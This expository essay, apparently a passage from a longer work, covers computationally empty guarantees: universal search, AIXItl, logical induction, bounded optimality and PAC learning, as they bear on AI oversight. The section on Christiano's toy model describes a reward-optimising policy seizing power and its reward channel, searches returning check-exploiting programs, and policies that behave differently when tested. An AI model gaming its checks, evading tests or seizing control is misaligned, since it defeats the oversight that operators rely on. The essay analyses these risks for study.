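# Brute-force guarantees that need infeasible computation, and what they mean for AI oversight

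## What makes a guarantee computationally empty

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve a problem. Some of its best-known theorems guarantee that a method will succeed but put no realistic limit on the work involved. Such a guarantee is *computationally empty* if it is true but the method requires an infeasible amount of work at the problem sizes that matter. Several proposals for overseeing AI systems rest on such theorems, so it matters which part of the work is infeasible and whether it can be avoided.

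A combination lock with 100 digits has 10^100 possible combinations. Anyone who has the right one can enter it and see within a second whether the lock opens. Someone without it can try every combination in turn, which is certain to work eventually. But a machine making a billion billion attempts a second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10^35 by now, and finishing the list would take roughly 10^64 times the present age of the universe. It is still true that there is a procedure that opens this lock, and the proof takes one line.

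### Finding, checking and growth

Brute force means trying every candidate, program, input or line of argument until one settles the question. It is always available when answers are easy to check, but it usually takes too much computation to be practical. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the gap between solving and checking with Sudoku, where a puzzle can be painstaking to solve but a completed grid takes seconds to check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. But three billion users form more than 10^2228 groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than going through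 them.

Such searches are hopeless because the work grows so quickly with the size of the input, conventionally written *n*. If a method takes n² steps, a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes an input of size 100 in ten microseconds. If it takes 2^n steps, the same computer needs 13 days at size 50 and about 40 trillion years at size 100. Growth like n² or n³ is called polynomial, and growth like 2^n is called exponential. Complexity theorists generally call polynomial methods efficient and exponential ones inefficient.

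Treating "polynomial" as shorthand for "usable" has an obvious weakness, which Aaronson (2011) concedes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. A method taking 1.00000001^n steps is exponential and one taking n^10000 steps is polynomial, yet in practice anyone would prefer the exponential one. The polynomial method starts to need fewer steps only when n passes about 31 trillion, and by then both need around 10^135,000. Aaronson defends the convention on empirical grounds, saying that polynomial methods have turned out to be usable often enough for theorists to become comfortable with the shorthand. That is a reasonable defence of the convention, but it doesn't establish whether the method in any particular theorem is usable.

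Theorists state growth rates in O-notation. To write that a method runs in time O(g(n)) is to claim that two fixed numbers C and n₀ exist such that

$$T(n) \le C \cdot g(n) \quad \text{for all } n \ge n_0,$$

where T(n) is the number of steps on the worst input of size n. The notation leaves out both numbers. C is the constant factor, and n₀ is what stands behind the words "for large enough n". Either can be enormous. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour, for instance, proved that a whole family of problems about networks has polynomial-time algorithms, with constants so large that the algorithm designer David Johnson would sooner have taken |V|^70 steps (|V| being the number of points in the network) than a *constant* number of steps, had the constant been one of theirs. Johnson had in mind any network that fits in the known universe.

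The best example for n₀ is recent. In satisfiability, or SAT, the input is a logical formula built from true/false variables, and the task is to determine whether some setting of the variables makes the formula true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the worst-case time for this is exponential. Cook (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that it is wrong. Models from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a running time whose exponent becomes vanishingly small compared with n as n grows. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the better of the two variants of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That threshold has 39,457 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the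 observable universe has about 80, so OpenAI's algorithm is brute force on every formula that any computer could store.

Putting a realistic n into the formula does not help much in estimating the cost either. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm against structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind the newest encryption standards. Its running time is n^O(log n) when another parameter, the rank, stays fixed. In the two main standards n is 256, so ignoring the constant hidden by the O and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives 2^64 steps, which is a lot but might be feasible. However, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, puts the true cost far above 2^1000 quantum operations even for the smallest parameters in the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's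 lattice cryptography results*, accordingly advises organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now. The cryptographers' statement also notes that these standards reach higher security by raising the rank while n stays at 256, so the real systems do not grow in the way that "for large enough n" assumes.

### NP and PSPACE

P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems where every yes answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The Facebook problem is in NP because the list of 300 names is such evidence. If P equals NP, every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. This question was still open in December 2026, but most theorists believe P does not equal NP.

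PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins from a given position in Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells to connect opposite sides of a board. On an 11-by-11 board there are up to 121!, or about 8 × 10^200, orders in which the players could fill the cells. A computer can go through them one at a time, remembering only the current line of play, which has at most 121 moves, and its findings at each move. Every NP problem is also in PSPACE, since a computer can test candidates one by one and reuse the same memory. As far as anyone knows, Hex lacks the short piece of evidence that NP problems have. A winning strategy has to include a reply to everything the opponent might do, and written out in full it can be astronomically long.

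### Provers and verifiers

It helps to split the work between a *verifier* and a *prover*. The verifier checks a proposed answer with limited computation. The prover is more powerful but untrusted, and tries to convince the verifier. In the Facebook problem, the prover supplies 300 names and the verifier looks up the pairs.

Two properties make such an arrangement worth having. *Completeness* means that a prover can successfully defend a true claim, so if the 300 friends exist, some list passes the check. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects a false claim whatever a dishonest prover does, so if no such group exists, no list passes. (Protocols that use randomness allow a small chance of error in both.) Soundness doesn't require the prover to do anything, so a theorem can allow a dishonest prover unlimited computation, which makes the theorem stronger. But completeness depends on someone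 carrying out the *honest strategy*, the behaviour that the protocol prescribes for a party defending the truth. If that strategy takes 10^2228 steps, the protocol is complete in theory, but in practice the honest prover has nothing to give the verifier.

An *oracle* is a black box that a party can query but not inspect. The lock is an oracle as long as nobody opens its casing. With an oracle, one can prove that brute force is the best method: finding a randomly chosen combination takes about 5 × 10^99 attempts on average, whatever the order of the guesses. A SAT solver, by contrast, can read the formula and exploit its structure, which is a large part of why nobody has proved that SAT is hard. Researchers in AI oversight use oracles to model human judgment. A protocol can query what a person would conclude about a question, but it has no access to a rule that determines the person's answers.

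### Where the cost goes

With these terms, the guarantees share a common form:

$$\exists S \;\; \forall x: \quad x \text{ has a solution} \;\Rightarrow\; V(x, S(x)) = \text{accept}.$$

In words, there is a procedure or strategy S such that, for every problem x that has a solution, the verifier V accepts what S produces. The theorem usually bounds the running time of V, but the formula has no term for the running time of S, so infeasible work can enter in three places.

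A guarantee can be computationally empty because of its constant factor. Leonid Levin's universal search, which runs all programs in parallel, matches the fastest program for any checkable problem up to a constant, but the constant grows exponentially with that program's length. The infeasible computation can also be in the learner's search. A theorem may guarantee that a few thousand examples are enough to identify a good rule, but leave the learner to find that rule among, say, 2^1000 candidates. Finally, it can be in the honest prover's work. The classical theorems on interactive proofs, where a weak verifier questions an all-powerful prover, limit only the verifier's computation. If the prover is an AI system, it may need infeasible computation to prove a true claim.

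To judge a guarantee of this form, we need to know who does the work, how much work there is at a realistic size, and what restriction would reduce it. For the lock, the person without the combination does the work, which takes up to 10^100 attempts. If we restrict the example to locks that click whenever a single digit is right, each digit takes at most ten tries and the whole combination at most 1,000. At one try a second, the lock is open in under 17 minutes. The guarantee is now useful rather than empty because a partial answer gives partial information, even though there are still 10^100 combinations.

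### What emptiness is not

A false guarantee fails no matter how much computation anyone has. A lock-opening procedure that skips every combination beginning with zero fails on a tenth of all locks, while a full search works on all of them. An oversight scheme needs a new theorem if a critic finds a counterexample to its guarantee, but if the objection is that it requires too much computation, it needs a more efficient method or a narrower problem.

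A problem is undecidable if no program can solve it on every input, however long it runs. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure to settle any mathematical statement, but work by Gödel, Church and Turing in the 1930s showed that none exists. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson recounts, Gödel asked a related question, whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This question is decidable, because a computer can check all 2^n strings of n bits. But at n = 1000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation before the search ends. Gödel's version is a case of computational emptiness because a procedure exists but nobody can run it, whereas Hilbert's problem has no procedure at all.

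Worst-case hardness is the property most easily confused with computational emptiness. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) defines a problem's complexity as the *maximum* amount of resources needed at each input size, so one hard input per size is enough to make a problem hard, even if typical inputs are much easier. Engineers solve large SAT formulas every day with conflict-driven clause learning, in which the solver guesses values for variables and, whenever the guesses lead to a contradiction, records a new rule that excludes the combination responsible. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, and that P could differ from NP while solvers still work on the problems people care about. Similarly, a former US government cryptographer told Basu and Sabin that a proof that P = NP would leave nearly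 all cryptography "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

Hardness results can also be weak at realistic sizes. In November 2026 Anthropic proved the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which concerns the permanent, a relative of the determinant without the minus signs. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the permanent of an n-by-n matrix needs at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, where Ω, like O, leaves out a constant. With that constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the bound is only about three million operations for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, which has a million entries.

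Worst cases still matter when typical ones are easy, because an untrusted prover who chooses the verifier's problem can search for hard ones. Relying on typical cases works when nature or an engineering department supplies the inputs.

### Galactic algorithms

The algorithmic version of a computationally empty guarantee is a galactic algorithm, which Lipton (2010) defines in *Galactic Algorithms* as one with wonderful asymptotic behaviour that nobody ever uses to compute anything. Ken Regan coined the name. Lipton did not mean it as an insult, and he included one of his own algorithms. Galactic algorithms may still be valuable because their techniques may work elsewhere, computers may change enough to run them, later researchers may reduce the computation they need, and they can disprove a conjectured limit.

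The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis fits that last reason because theorists had derived many lower bounds from the hypothesis, and those derivations now start from a false premise. The other reasons have precedents too. Robert Gallager's low-density parity-check codes, from 1960, needed too much computation to decode on the hardware of the time, but they are now widely used.

Whether an algorithm deserves the label depends partly on measurement. Lipton listed Volker Strassen's fast matrix multiplication method. Michael Mitzenmacher objected in the comments that students who implement it every year find it faster once matrices reach a few dozen rows. Others replied that the break-even point is closer to 1,000 rows when the comparison is with well-tuned standard code. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the theoretical record is now far below Strassen's,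 at n^(2.25+ε) steps for any ε above zero, but the exponent doesn't settle where the break-even point is.

Experts' forecasts about the 2026 results differ in the same way. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, calls the lattice attack impractical because of its constants, but adds that constants "can be and very often are improved". The cryptographers' group also thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version of the new SAT algorithms will ever beat clause learning in practice. Both forecasts may well be right, but they are judgements about particular algorithms and don't follow from the asymptotic bounds.

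## Universal search: an optimal algorithm nobody can run

Suppose there are two algorithms for a problem and nobody knows which is faster. Running both in parallel at half speed, and stopping when either one finishes, takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) uses this trick to introduce universal search, which does the same with all algorithms at once. On any problem whose answers are easy to check, universal search is as fast as the fastest program up to a constant factor, but that factor is so large that the method is useless in practice.

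The idea comes from Leonid Levin, then a young mathematician in the Soviet Union. *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973) mainly shows that six search problems are at least as hard as every other problem of their kind, a founding result of the theory of NP. Its last theorem states in one sentence that every such problem has an optimal algorithm, but doesn't describe the algorithm. In a 2021 talk, *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin recalled that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had found the optimality result too abstract and preferred the hardness result. When Levin then ran into trouble with the communist authorities, friends urged him to publish everything while he still could, and Kolmogorov agreed to let him include the optimal search.

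### Running every program at once

The search takes an input x and a check that determines whether a proposed answer is right. Programs are strings of 0s and 1s, in a code where no complete program is the beginning of another. The search runs all of them on x in parallel and devotes a fraction 2^(−l) of its time to each l-bit program. It checks each output as it appears and stops at the first one that passes.

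Infinitely many programs can share one computer in this way because the fractions add up to at most 1. The fraction for a program of length l, 2^(−l), is the probability that a series of fair coin tosses begins with that program's bits, and no series can begin with two different programs.

An ordinary computer has to run the programs in turn. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version of the search that proceeds in rounds, with a budget of t steps that starts at 2 and doubles each round. In each round, every program of length l starts from the beginning and runs for t·2^(−l) steps. With a budget of 8, a one-bit program runs for four steps, a two-bit program for two and a three-bit program for one. Longer programs don't run until a later round.

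Now say that some program p of length l solves the problem, and that running it and checking its output takes t* steps. The search succeeds at the latest in the first round whose budget T is at least 2^l·t*. Since the budget doubles every time, T is less than 2·2^l·t*. All the rounds up to that point take 2 + 4 + … + T steps, which is less than 2T. Therefore

$$\text{total time} < 4 \cdot 2^{l} \cdot t^{*}.$$

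Chedid gets a factor of 2 instead of 4 by assuming that the budget exactly matches what p needs. If all programs really ran at once, there would be no such factor. The important factor is 2^l, which O-notation leaves out because it doesn't depend on x.

The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, including programs that nobody has written. If P equals NP, for example, universal search already finds solutions to every NP problem in polynomial time, and anyone could type it in today without knowing the fast algorithm. The algorithm that Anthropic published in 2026 for 3-SAT, a standard form of SAT, provides an actual case. Its running time grows more slowly than any exponential, so universal search has been a subexponential method for finding solutions to 3-SAT formulas since 1973, and for 53 years nobody knew. (If a formula has no solution, no output ever passes the check and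 the search runs forever.)

### What the constant costs

If the best solver is 100 bits long and takes a millisecond, including the check, the bound is about 2^100 milliseconds even without the extra factor of 4. That is 4 × 10^19 years, roughly three billion times the age of the universe. A 100-bit program is very short, less than 13 characters of text. For a 1,000-byte solver, the bound is about 10^2408 times as long as the solver and the check take.

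A year of searching would cover programs of up to 34 bits that run in a millisecond. A million computers would extend that to 54 bits, or just under seven bytes. At such sizes the search hardly differs from guessing. One program on the list just prints the right answer, and if the answer is shorter than the best solving program, the search will usually find the printing program first.

Optimality up to a constant is such a weak property that very different schedules share it. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) discusses a simpler search that runs program 1 every second step, program 2 every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Program k runs 2^k times slower than it would alone. There are up to 2^100 programs of 100 bits, so k can be astronomically large and 2^k far larger still. Yet Hutter points out that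 this search is only a constant factor slower than Levin's, because Levin's search is itself one of the programs on the list.

The constant also depends on the programming language. If the language has a one-symbol instruction for a good SAT solver, the factor for SAT is tiny, but somebody must have found the solver before designing the language. The 2^l factor comes from searching for whatever the language doesn't already contain. Ray Solomonoff therefore proposed letting new programs call the solutions to earlier problems, which makes the new programs shorter.

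Levin doubts that the constant has to be enormous. In the 2021 talk he notes that every wasted bit in a language doubles the search time, so a good universal search needs a very concise language. He suspects that human brains have one built in, because they evolved for jumping in trees and yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. This is not strong evidence about searches that start from nothing, since mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove the theorem and the eventual proof relied on concepts that others had developed in the meantime. Levin calls his view a feeling, but he also turns it into a precise question about colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no connected points match, a problem as hard as any search problem. He asks whether every algorithm for it can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of networks, and presents the question as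 open.

### Why the check has to be fast

Most programs either never stop or print something irrelevant. Without a check, the search would end with the first program that prints anything. The check also has to be quick, because t* includes the checking time and the bound multiplies t* by 2^l. If checking took an hour in the 100-bit example, the bound would rise from 4 × 10^19 years to more than 10^26 years.

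This restricts the method more than it may seem. Hutter gives the example of multiplying two n-by-n matrices. The fastest method he knew for verifying a product took about n^2.81 steps, as many as computing the product with Strassen's method. One check would therefore cancel any time saved by a faster algorithm, and the search has to make a great many checks. For other problems, there is no obvious check. Confirming that a chess move is the best one, for example, can take as much work as finding it.

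### Hutter's algorithm

Hutter's algorithm doesn't need the check. It starts from a specification of the problem, such as a program p* that always computes the right answer but may be very slow. It then runs three processes in parallel.

Process A gets 10% of the time and searches all possible proofs in a formal system of logic for those showing that some program p gives the same output as p* on every input and takes at most t_p(x) steps on input x. It adds each such program to a list. Process B gets another 10% and calculates t_p(x) for the programs on the list, using shares of time that shrink exponentially with length, as in Levin's search. It records which program has the lowest bound. Process C gets the remaining 80% and runs the program that currently has the lowest bound for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on. Before each new attempt, it switches programs if B has found one with a lower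 bound. The algorithm ends when C's program finishes.

For every p that has such a proof, the running time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

where time_{t_p}(x) is how long it takes to calculate the bound t_p(x), and d_p and c_p are constants that don't depend on x. The 5 comes from process C, which can waste up to four times the necessary steps through its doubling and has only 80% of the computer.

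Levin's search keeps running bad programs because it can check only single outputs. A proof covers a program's behaviour on all inputs, so once process A has found it, process C can concentrate on one program. The search for the proof takes the same time whether x is small or large, so on large enough inputs it adds little to the running time, and the algorithm is at most about five times slower than the fastest program with a proof and an easily calculated time bound. Hutter restricts the comparison to provable programs partly to get around Manuel Blum's theorem that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster ones.

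The price is the constant c_p. If the shortest suitable proof has L bits, Hutter's estimate is

$$c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{L+1} \cdot O(L^2).$$

For a proof of 1,000 bits, and with the constant in the O set to 1, this is about 10^309 steps. A thousand bits is 125 characters, which is barely enough to state a theorem about a program, let alone prove it. The factor 2^l from Levin's search also remains as part of d_p, where it multiplies the time for calculating the bound. If the only way to find out how long a program takes is to run it, the factor multiplies the whole running time again.

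Hutter calls the estimates for both constants "tremendous" and describes his result as another warning about O-notation, in which even 10^42 counts as O(1). Schmidhuber (2003) makes the same point in *The New AI*, where he regards the optimality of both searches as something of an academic exercise. These optimality results prove that a single program can in principle be nearly as fast as any other, but they don't help anyone find a fast program.

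### Ideal agents built the same way

Theorists have used this construction to define ideal agents as well as ideal solvers. Hutter's agent AIXI weights every computable explanation of its observations so far by 2^(−l), where l is the explanation's length, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can calculate this exactly, so Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* adds a computable version, AIXItl, which competes only with programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision.

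AIXItl has no quick way to check which of the actions proposed by the 2^l programs is best, so it requires each program to output an estimate of its own future reward along with its action. Since a program could print a huge number, the agent admits only programs that come with a proof, of at most l_P bits, that they never overestimate. It searches all 2^(l_P) candidate proofs once, before it starts. Then, for every decision, it runs each admitted program for up to t steps and takes the action with the highest estimate.

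Each decision takes on the order of 2^l·t steps. If l = 100 and t steps take a millisecond, a single action again takes about 4 × 10^19 years. For programs of up to a megabyte, the factor 2^l has more than two million digits. The set-up takes on the order of l_P²·2^(l_P) steps. Hutter expects the set-up to take far more steps than all the decisions together, because proofs about a program are typically much longer than the program.

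The theorem also guarantees less than "optimal" suggests. AIXItl is at least as good as any program within its limits, but only as measured by the estimates that the programs can prove. A program that acts brilliantly but can't prove a high estimate ranks below a mediocre one that can. Hutter thinks it unlikely that making good decisions is completely separate from being able to justify them, but accepts that turning a justification into a proof may take unreasonably long. An earlier variant in the same work has a different weakness. In chess, it would outperform any player that uses t steps for a brute-force search through the possible moves, but such players are very poor.

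Such agents have limits even with unlimited computation. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak sense in which an agent could eventually become optimal in every computable environment, and proves that no agent achieves the strong one. The weak one is achievable only for some ways of discounting future rewards, and the agent the paper constructs to achieve it is not computable.

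Logical induction applies similar ideas to beliefs about mathematics. A reasoner may know how to compute a distant digit of π without having had time to do it, and standard probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treat the reasoner's probabilities as market prices, where a share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. Among other good properties, a logical inductor eventually gives a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of π being 7, if the late digits are hard to predict.

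The algorithm that achieves this combines all polynomial-time traders into one large trader, in which trader number k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b). Each day n, it searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the trader's total gain stays below one dollar. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, and the algorithm finds them by trying every possible list of prices. For each list, it has to check every combination of truth values, which means up to 2^100 cases if the trader deals in 100 statements.

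Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also prove that no computable function can give, for every provable statement, a day by which a logical inductor will be confident of it, and a faster algorithm wouldn't change this. With such a function, a computer could search for a proof of a statement while watching for a day when its price is too low for a provable statement. One of the two would always turn up eventually, so the computer could determine whether any given statement is provable, which no algorithm can do. By contrast, one can calculate the constant in Levin's search from the length of the program.

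### Targets and bounded optimality

The usual defence of these constructions is that they define a target. Someone who couldn't write a program for a task even for an infinitely fast computer doesn't yet understand the task. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. He lacked the idea of searching through moves and replies, and a faster machine wouldn't have supplied it. The AI pioneer John McCarthy wanted the field to work out what a system could do in principle before worrying about practice. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar claim for logical induction, that its criterion captures part of what it means to reason well about mathematics with limited resources.

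Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, think McCarthy was probably right about the early years of the field, but reject the target. In their terms, a perfectly rational agent always takes the best action immediately, which is impossible because thinking takes time. A *calculatively rational* agent eventually finds what would have been the best action when it started thinking. Their example is a chess program that chooses the right move but takes 10^50 times too long, and AIXItl has much the same problem. One could instead require the agent to choose the best computations before acting, but that choice is often harder than the original problem.

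Their alternative is *bounded optimality*, which applies to programs instead of actions. Given a machine M and an environment E, the best program is

$$p_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(p, M, E),$$

where 𝓛_M is the set of programs that can run on M, and V measures how well the agent does when M runs p in E. If a program thinks for too long, its score suffers. The optimum always exists if M has only finitely many programs, and by definition M can run it.

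The designer still has to find the best program. A machine with room for 1,000 bits has about 10^301 possible programs to compare, so in general bounded optimality moves the infeasible search from the agent to its designer. Russell and Subramanian make the search feasible for a simple class of machines by constructing the best configuration efficiently, which they illustrate with an automated mail sorter working under time pressure. For broader use they propose *asymptotic* bounded optimality, which requires a program to do as well as the best one only when it runs on a machine that is faster by some constant factor. This is easier to achieve, but it reintroduces the constant factor found in universal search.

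The disagreement is about whether an ideal is a good starting point for designing something practical. Russell and Subramanian suspect that it often isn't, though they say this is unproven. Levin's search is some evidence against their view, since Hutter and Schmidhuber both report that modified versions have solved real, if small, problems. But AIXItl's exhaustive search for proofs doesn't seem to have had any comparable success.

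### What free search would buy

All these constructions would work if computation were free. The AI researcher Paul Christiano asks whether that would be a good thing. *Aligning a toy model of optimization* imagines a magic box called Opt. It takes a program U that assigns a score to every string of n bits, and returns the string with the highest score:

$$\text{Opt}(U) = \arg\max_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} U(x).$$

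Brute force takes 2^n evaluations of U, but the box takes only as long as n evaluations. If each evaluation takes a millisecond and n = 1000, brute force takes about 3 × 10^290 years and the box takes one second. Christiano considers this vaguely similar to modern machine learning, especially if the strings are programs.

Using Opt twice is enough to build a powerful AI. The builders collect data from many sensors, including a channel that delivers a reward. They use Opt first to find a program that predicts this data well, and then to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high reward when interacting with the predictor. Over a long enough period, the best such policy may well acquire power and influence to secure its reward. One commenter on the post expects it to seize control of the reward channel. In that case, Opt would have worked perfectly, but the builders would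 have scored policies by reward when they wanted good behaviour.

Levin's search has the same problem, as a more modest example shows. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts lists, but the check tests only whether the output is in ascending order. A program that always outputs an empty list passes, and it is shorter than any program that sorts. If it is 50 bits shorter, its share of the search time is about 10^15 times larger. A search that returns whatever passes the check will return a program that exploits a flaw in the check whenever that program is easier to find than one that does the task. More computation doesn't help, because it only makes such flaws easier to find.

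Christiano's challenge is to use Opt to build an AI that is just as capable but remains responsive to its operators, with little overhead. He suggests searching for a policy that answers questions using all the knowledge encoded in the dangerous policy, then asking it what to do. This search needs a score that rewards honest and useful answers, and nobody knows how to write one down. He is also unsure whether proposals such as debate between AI systems could use Opt efficiently, because they may need a long series of searches, while the dangerous AI needs only two.

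Free search would make some kinds of oversight easier. Given a policy and a program that tests whether it behaves badly on a particular input, Opt can search all inputs of n bits for a failure. As a commenter noted, however, it can't directly search for a policy that never fails:

$$\exists \pi \;\; \forall x: \quad \pi \text{ behaves acceptably on } x.$$

To score a policy π, the program U would have to search through all inputs x itself, because the box can't be used inside the program it is given. Operators could still find a policy, search for an input on which it fails, and refuse to run the policy if they find one. In the worst case, they would have an AI that does nothing.

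That works only if they can test for bad behaviour. Another commenter doubted that anyone could write such a test for a policy that behaves differently when it is being tested. Christiano replied that if a test works on each individual input, the search will catch any policy that misbehaves on some input. He hoped to obtain the test mostly through Opt too. But searching for a good test requires a way to score tests, which raises the original problem again.

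Christiano also considers replacing the magic box with actual brute force. The resulting AI would be "terrible", because it would need 2^n evaluations per search, and a safe competitor could take almost as long. He thinks building a safe AI to match this one should be easier but still not trivial. If it proved impossible, he would be relatively pessimistic about making machine learning safe.

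## Learning theory: enough data, no feasible way to use it

Universal search needs a fast check that recognises right answers. In machine learning, the data can serve as the check, and a proposed rule passes if it labels every example correctly. Learning theory provides ways to calculate how many examples are needed before any rule that passes is very likely to be right about new cases too. The number is often modest, but it doesn't account for the work of finding such a rule, which can require an infeasible search.

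### Probably approximately correct

The standard definition of learning goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, which asks what a machine can learn from examples in a polynomial number of steps. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, illustrates it with a child who looks at pictures while an adult says which ones show a dog. An unknown rule f determines the labels, and the learner knows only that f belongs to a certain class of rules. The objects come from an unknown probability distribution D. After m examples, the learner outputs a hypothesis h, whose error is the probability of mislabelling a new object from the same distribution:

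$$\text{error}(h) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) \neq f(x)].$$

An algorithm is a *PAC learner* (for "probably approximately correct") if, for any ε and δ above zero, this error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold whatever the distribution and whichever rule in the class is the true one. The definition allows some error because the examples may not include very rare objects, and some chance of failure because the examples may be unrepresentative.

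A PAC learner uses two resources, examples and running time. Servedio describes the idea that both must be central as a highly novel aspect of Valiant's model.

### The Occam bound

Let H be a finite set of hypotheses that includes the true rule, and suppose the learner outputs any member of H that matches all m examples. It fails only if some bad hypothesis, with an error above ε, also matches all of them. A given bad hypothesis labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it matches all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Since H has at most |H| bad hypotheses, the probability that any of them survives is below |H|·e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

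$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues developed this result, called the Occam bound after Occam's razor, in the 1980s. The logarithm of |H| is proportional to the number of bits needed to write down a hypothesis, so learning simpler hypotheses takes fewer examples.

Consider circuits of 1,000 logic gates. If each gate takes two inputs from among 2,048 possible wires, that is 11 bits per input, and two more bits select one of four types of gate. At 24 bits a gate, there are at most 2^24,000 circuits. For ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is

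$$m \ge 100\,(24{,}000 \ln 2 + \ln 100) \approx 1.66 \text{ million}.$$

So about 1.7 million examples are enough to learn any such circuit to 99% accuracy with 99% confidence. Testing one candidate on all of them takes 1.7 billion gate evaluations, or about two seconds at a billion a second. But brute force may have to test up to 2^24,000 candidates, a number with 7,225 digits. Each extra bit in a circuit's description adds only 69 examples to the bound but doubles the number of candidates. The guarantee is therefore of no practical use to a learner that relies on brute force, even though the amount of data is realistic.

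### When a larger class is easier to learn

Some classes have much faster methods than brute force. Whether a fast method exists can depend on the form in which the learner must express its answer, as Pitt and Valiant (1988) found for simple logical formulas in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*.

A 3-term DNF formula is true if all the conditions in at least one of its three lists hold, for example "grey and has a trunk, or large and has tusks, or has big ears and isn't a rabbit". With 100 yes/no features, each list can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are at most 27^100, or about 10^143, such formulas. By the Occam bound, about 33,400 examples are enough at ε = δ = 0.01. But Pitt and Valiant proved that no polynomial-time learner can reliably output a sufficiently accurate 3-term DNF formula, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial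 time.

The proof turns the three-colouring problem from Levin's talk into a learning problem. In the colouring problem, connected points of a network must have different colours. In the learning problem, each point has its own feature and a positive example in which only that feature is off. Each connection has a negative example in which only the features of its two endpoints are off. A valid colouring in red, green and blue gives a formula that fits these examples. Its red list requires the features of all points that aren't red, and the green and blue lists follow the same pattern. The positive example for a red point satisfies the red list, because the one feature that is off isn't on that list. A negative example could satisfy the red list only if both endpoints were red, which a valid colouring doesn't allow.

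Conversely, any 3-term formula that fits all the examples gives a valid colouring. If every example is equally likely and ε is small enough, a single mistake exceeds the permitted error, so a successful learner must fit them all. The learner would therefore solve the colouring problem, which is as hard as any problem in NP.

The problem becomes easy if the learner may answer with a different kind of formula. Multiplying out a 3-term DNF formula gives a 3-CNF formula, a list of clauses that must all be true, each with at most three alternatives. With 100 features, about 1.3 million clauses are possible. The learner starts with all of them and deletes every clause that some positive example violates. It never deletes a clause of the true formula, so the remaining list also rejects every negative example.

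There are far more 3-CNF formulas than 3-term DNF formulas, so the Occam bound rises to 91 million examples, about 2,700 times as many. But the learner no longer has to search through 10^143 formulas. It can instead compare every clause with every example, which takes 1.2 × 10^14 checks, or 33 hours at a billion checks a second.

Pitt and Valiant also point out that if P equals NP, most reasonable classes are learnable, because a polynomial-time algorithm could then find a hypothesis that matches the data. So every proof that a class is hard to learn efficiently relies on an unproven assumption, at least if testing a hypothesis on an example is easy.

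### Decryption as a learning problem

A learner that only has to make good predictions can express its hypothesis in any form. Proving that learning is hard for such learners requires a different kind of argument, which Kearns and Valiant (1994) took from cryptography in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*.

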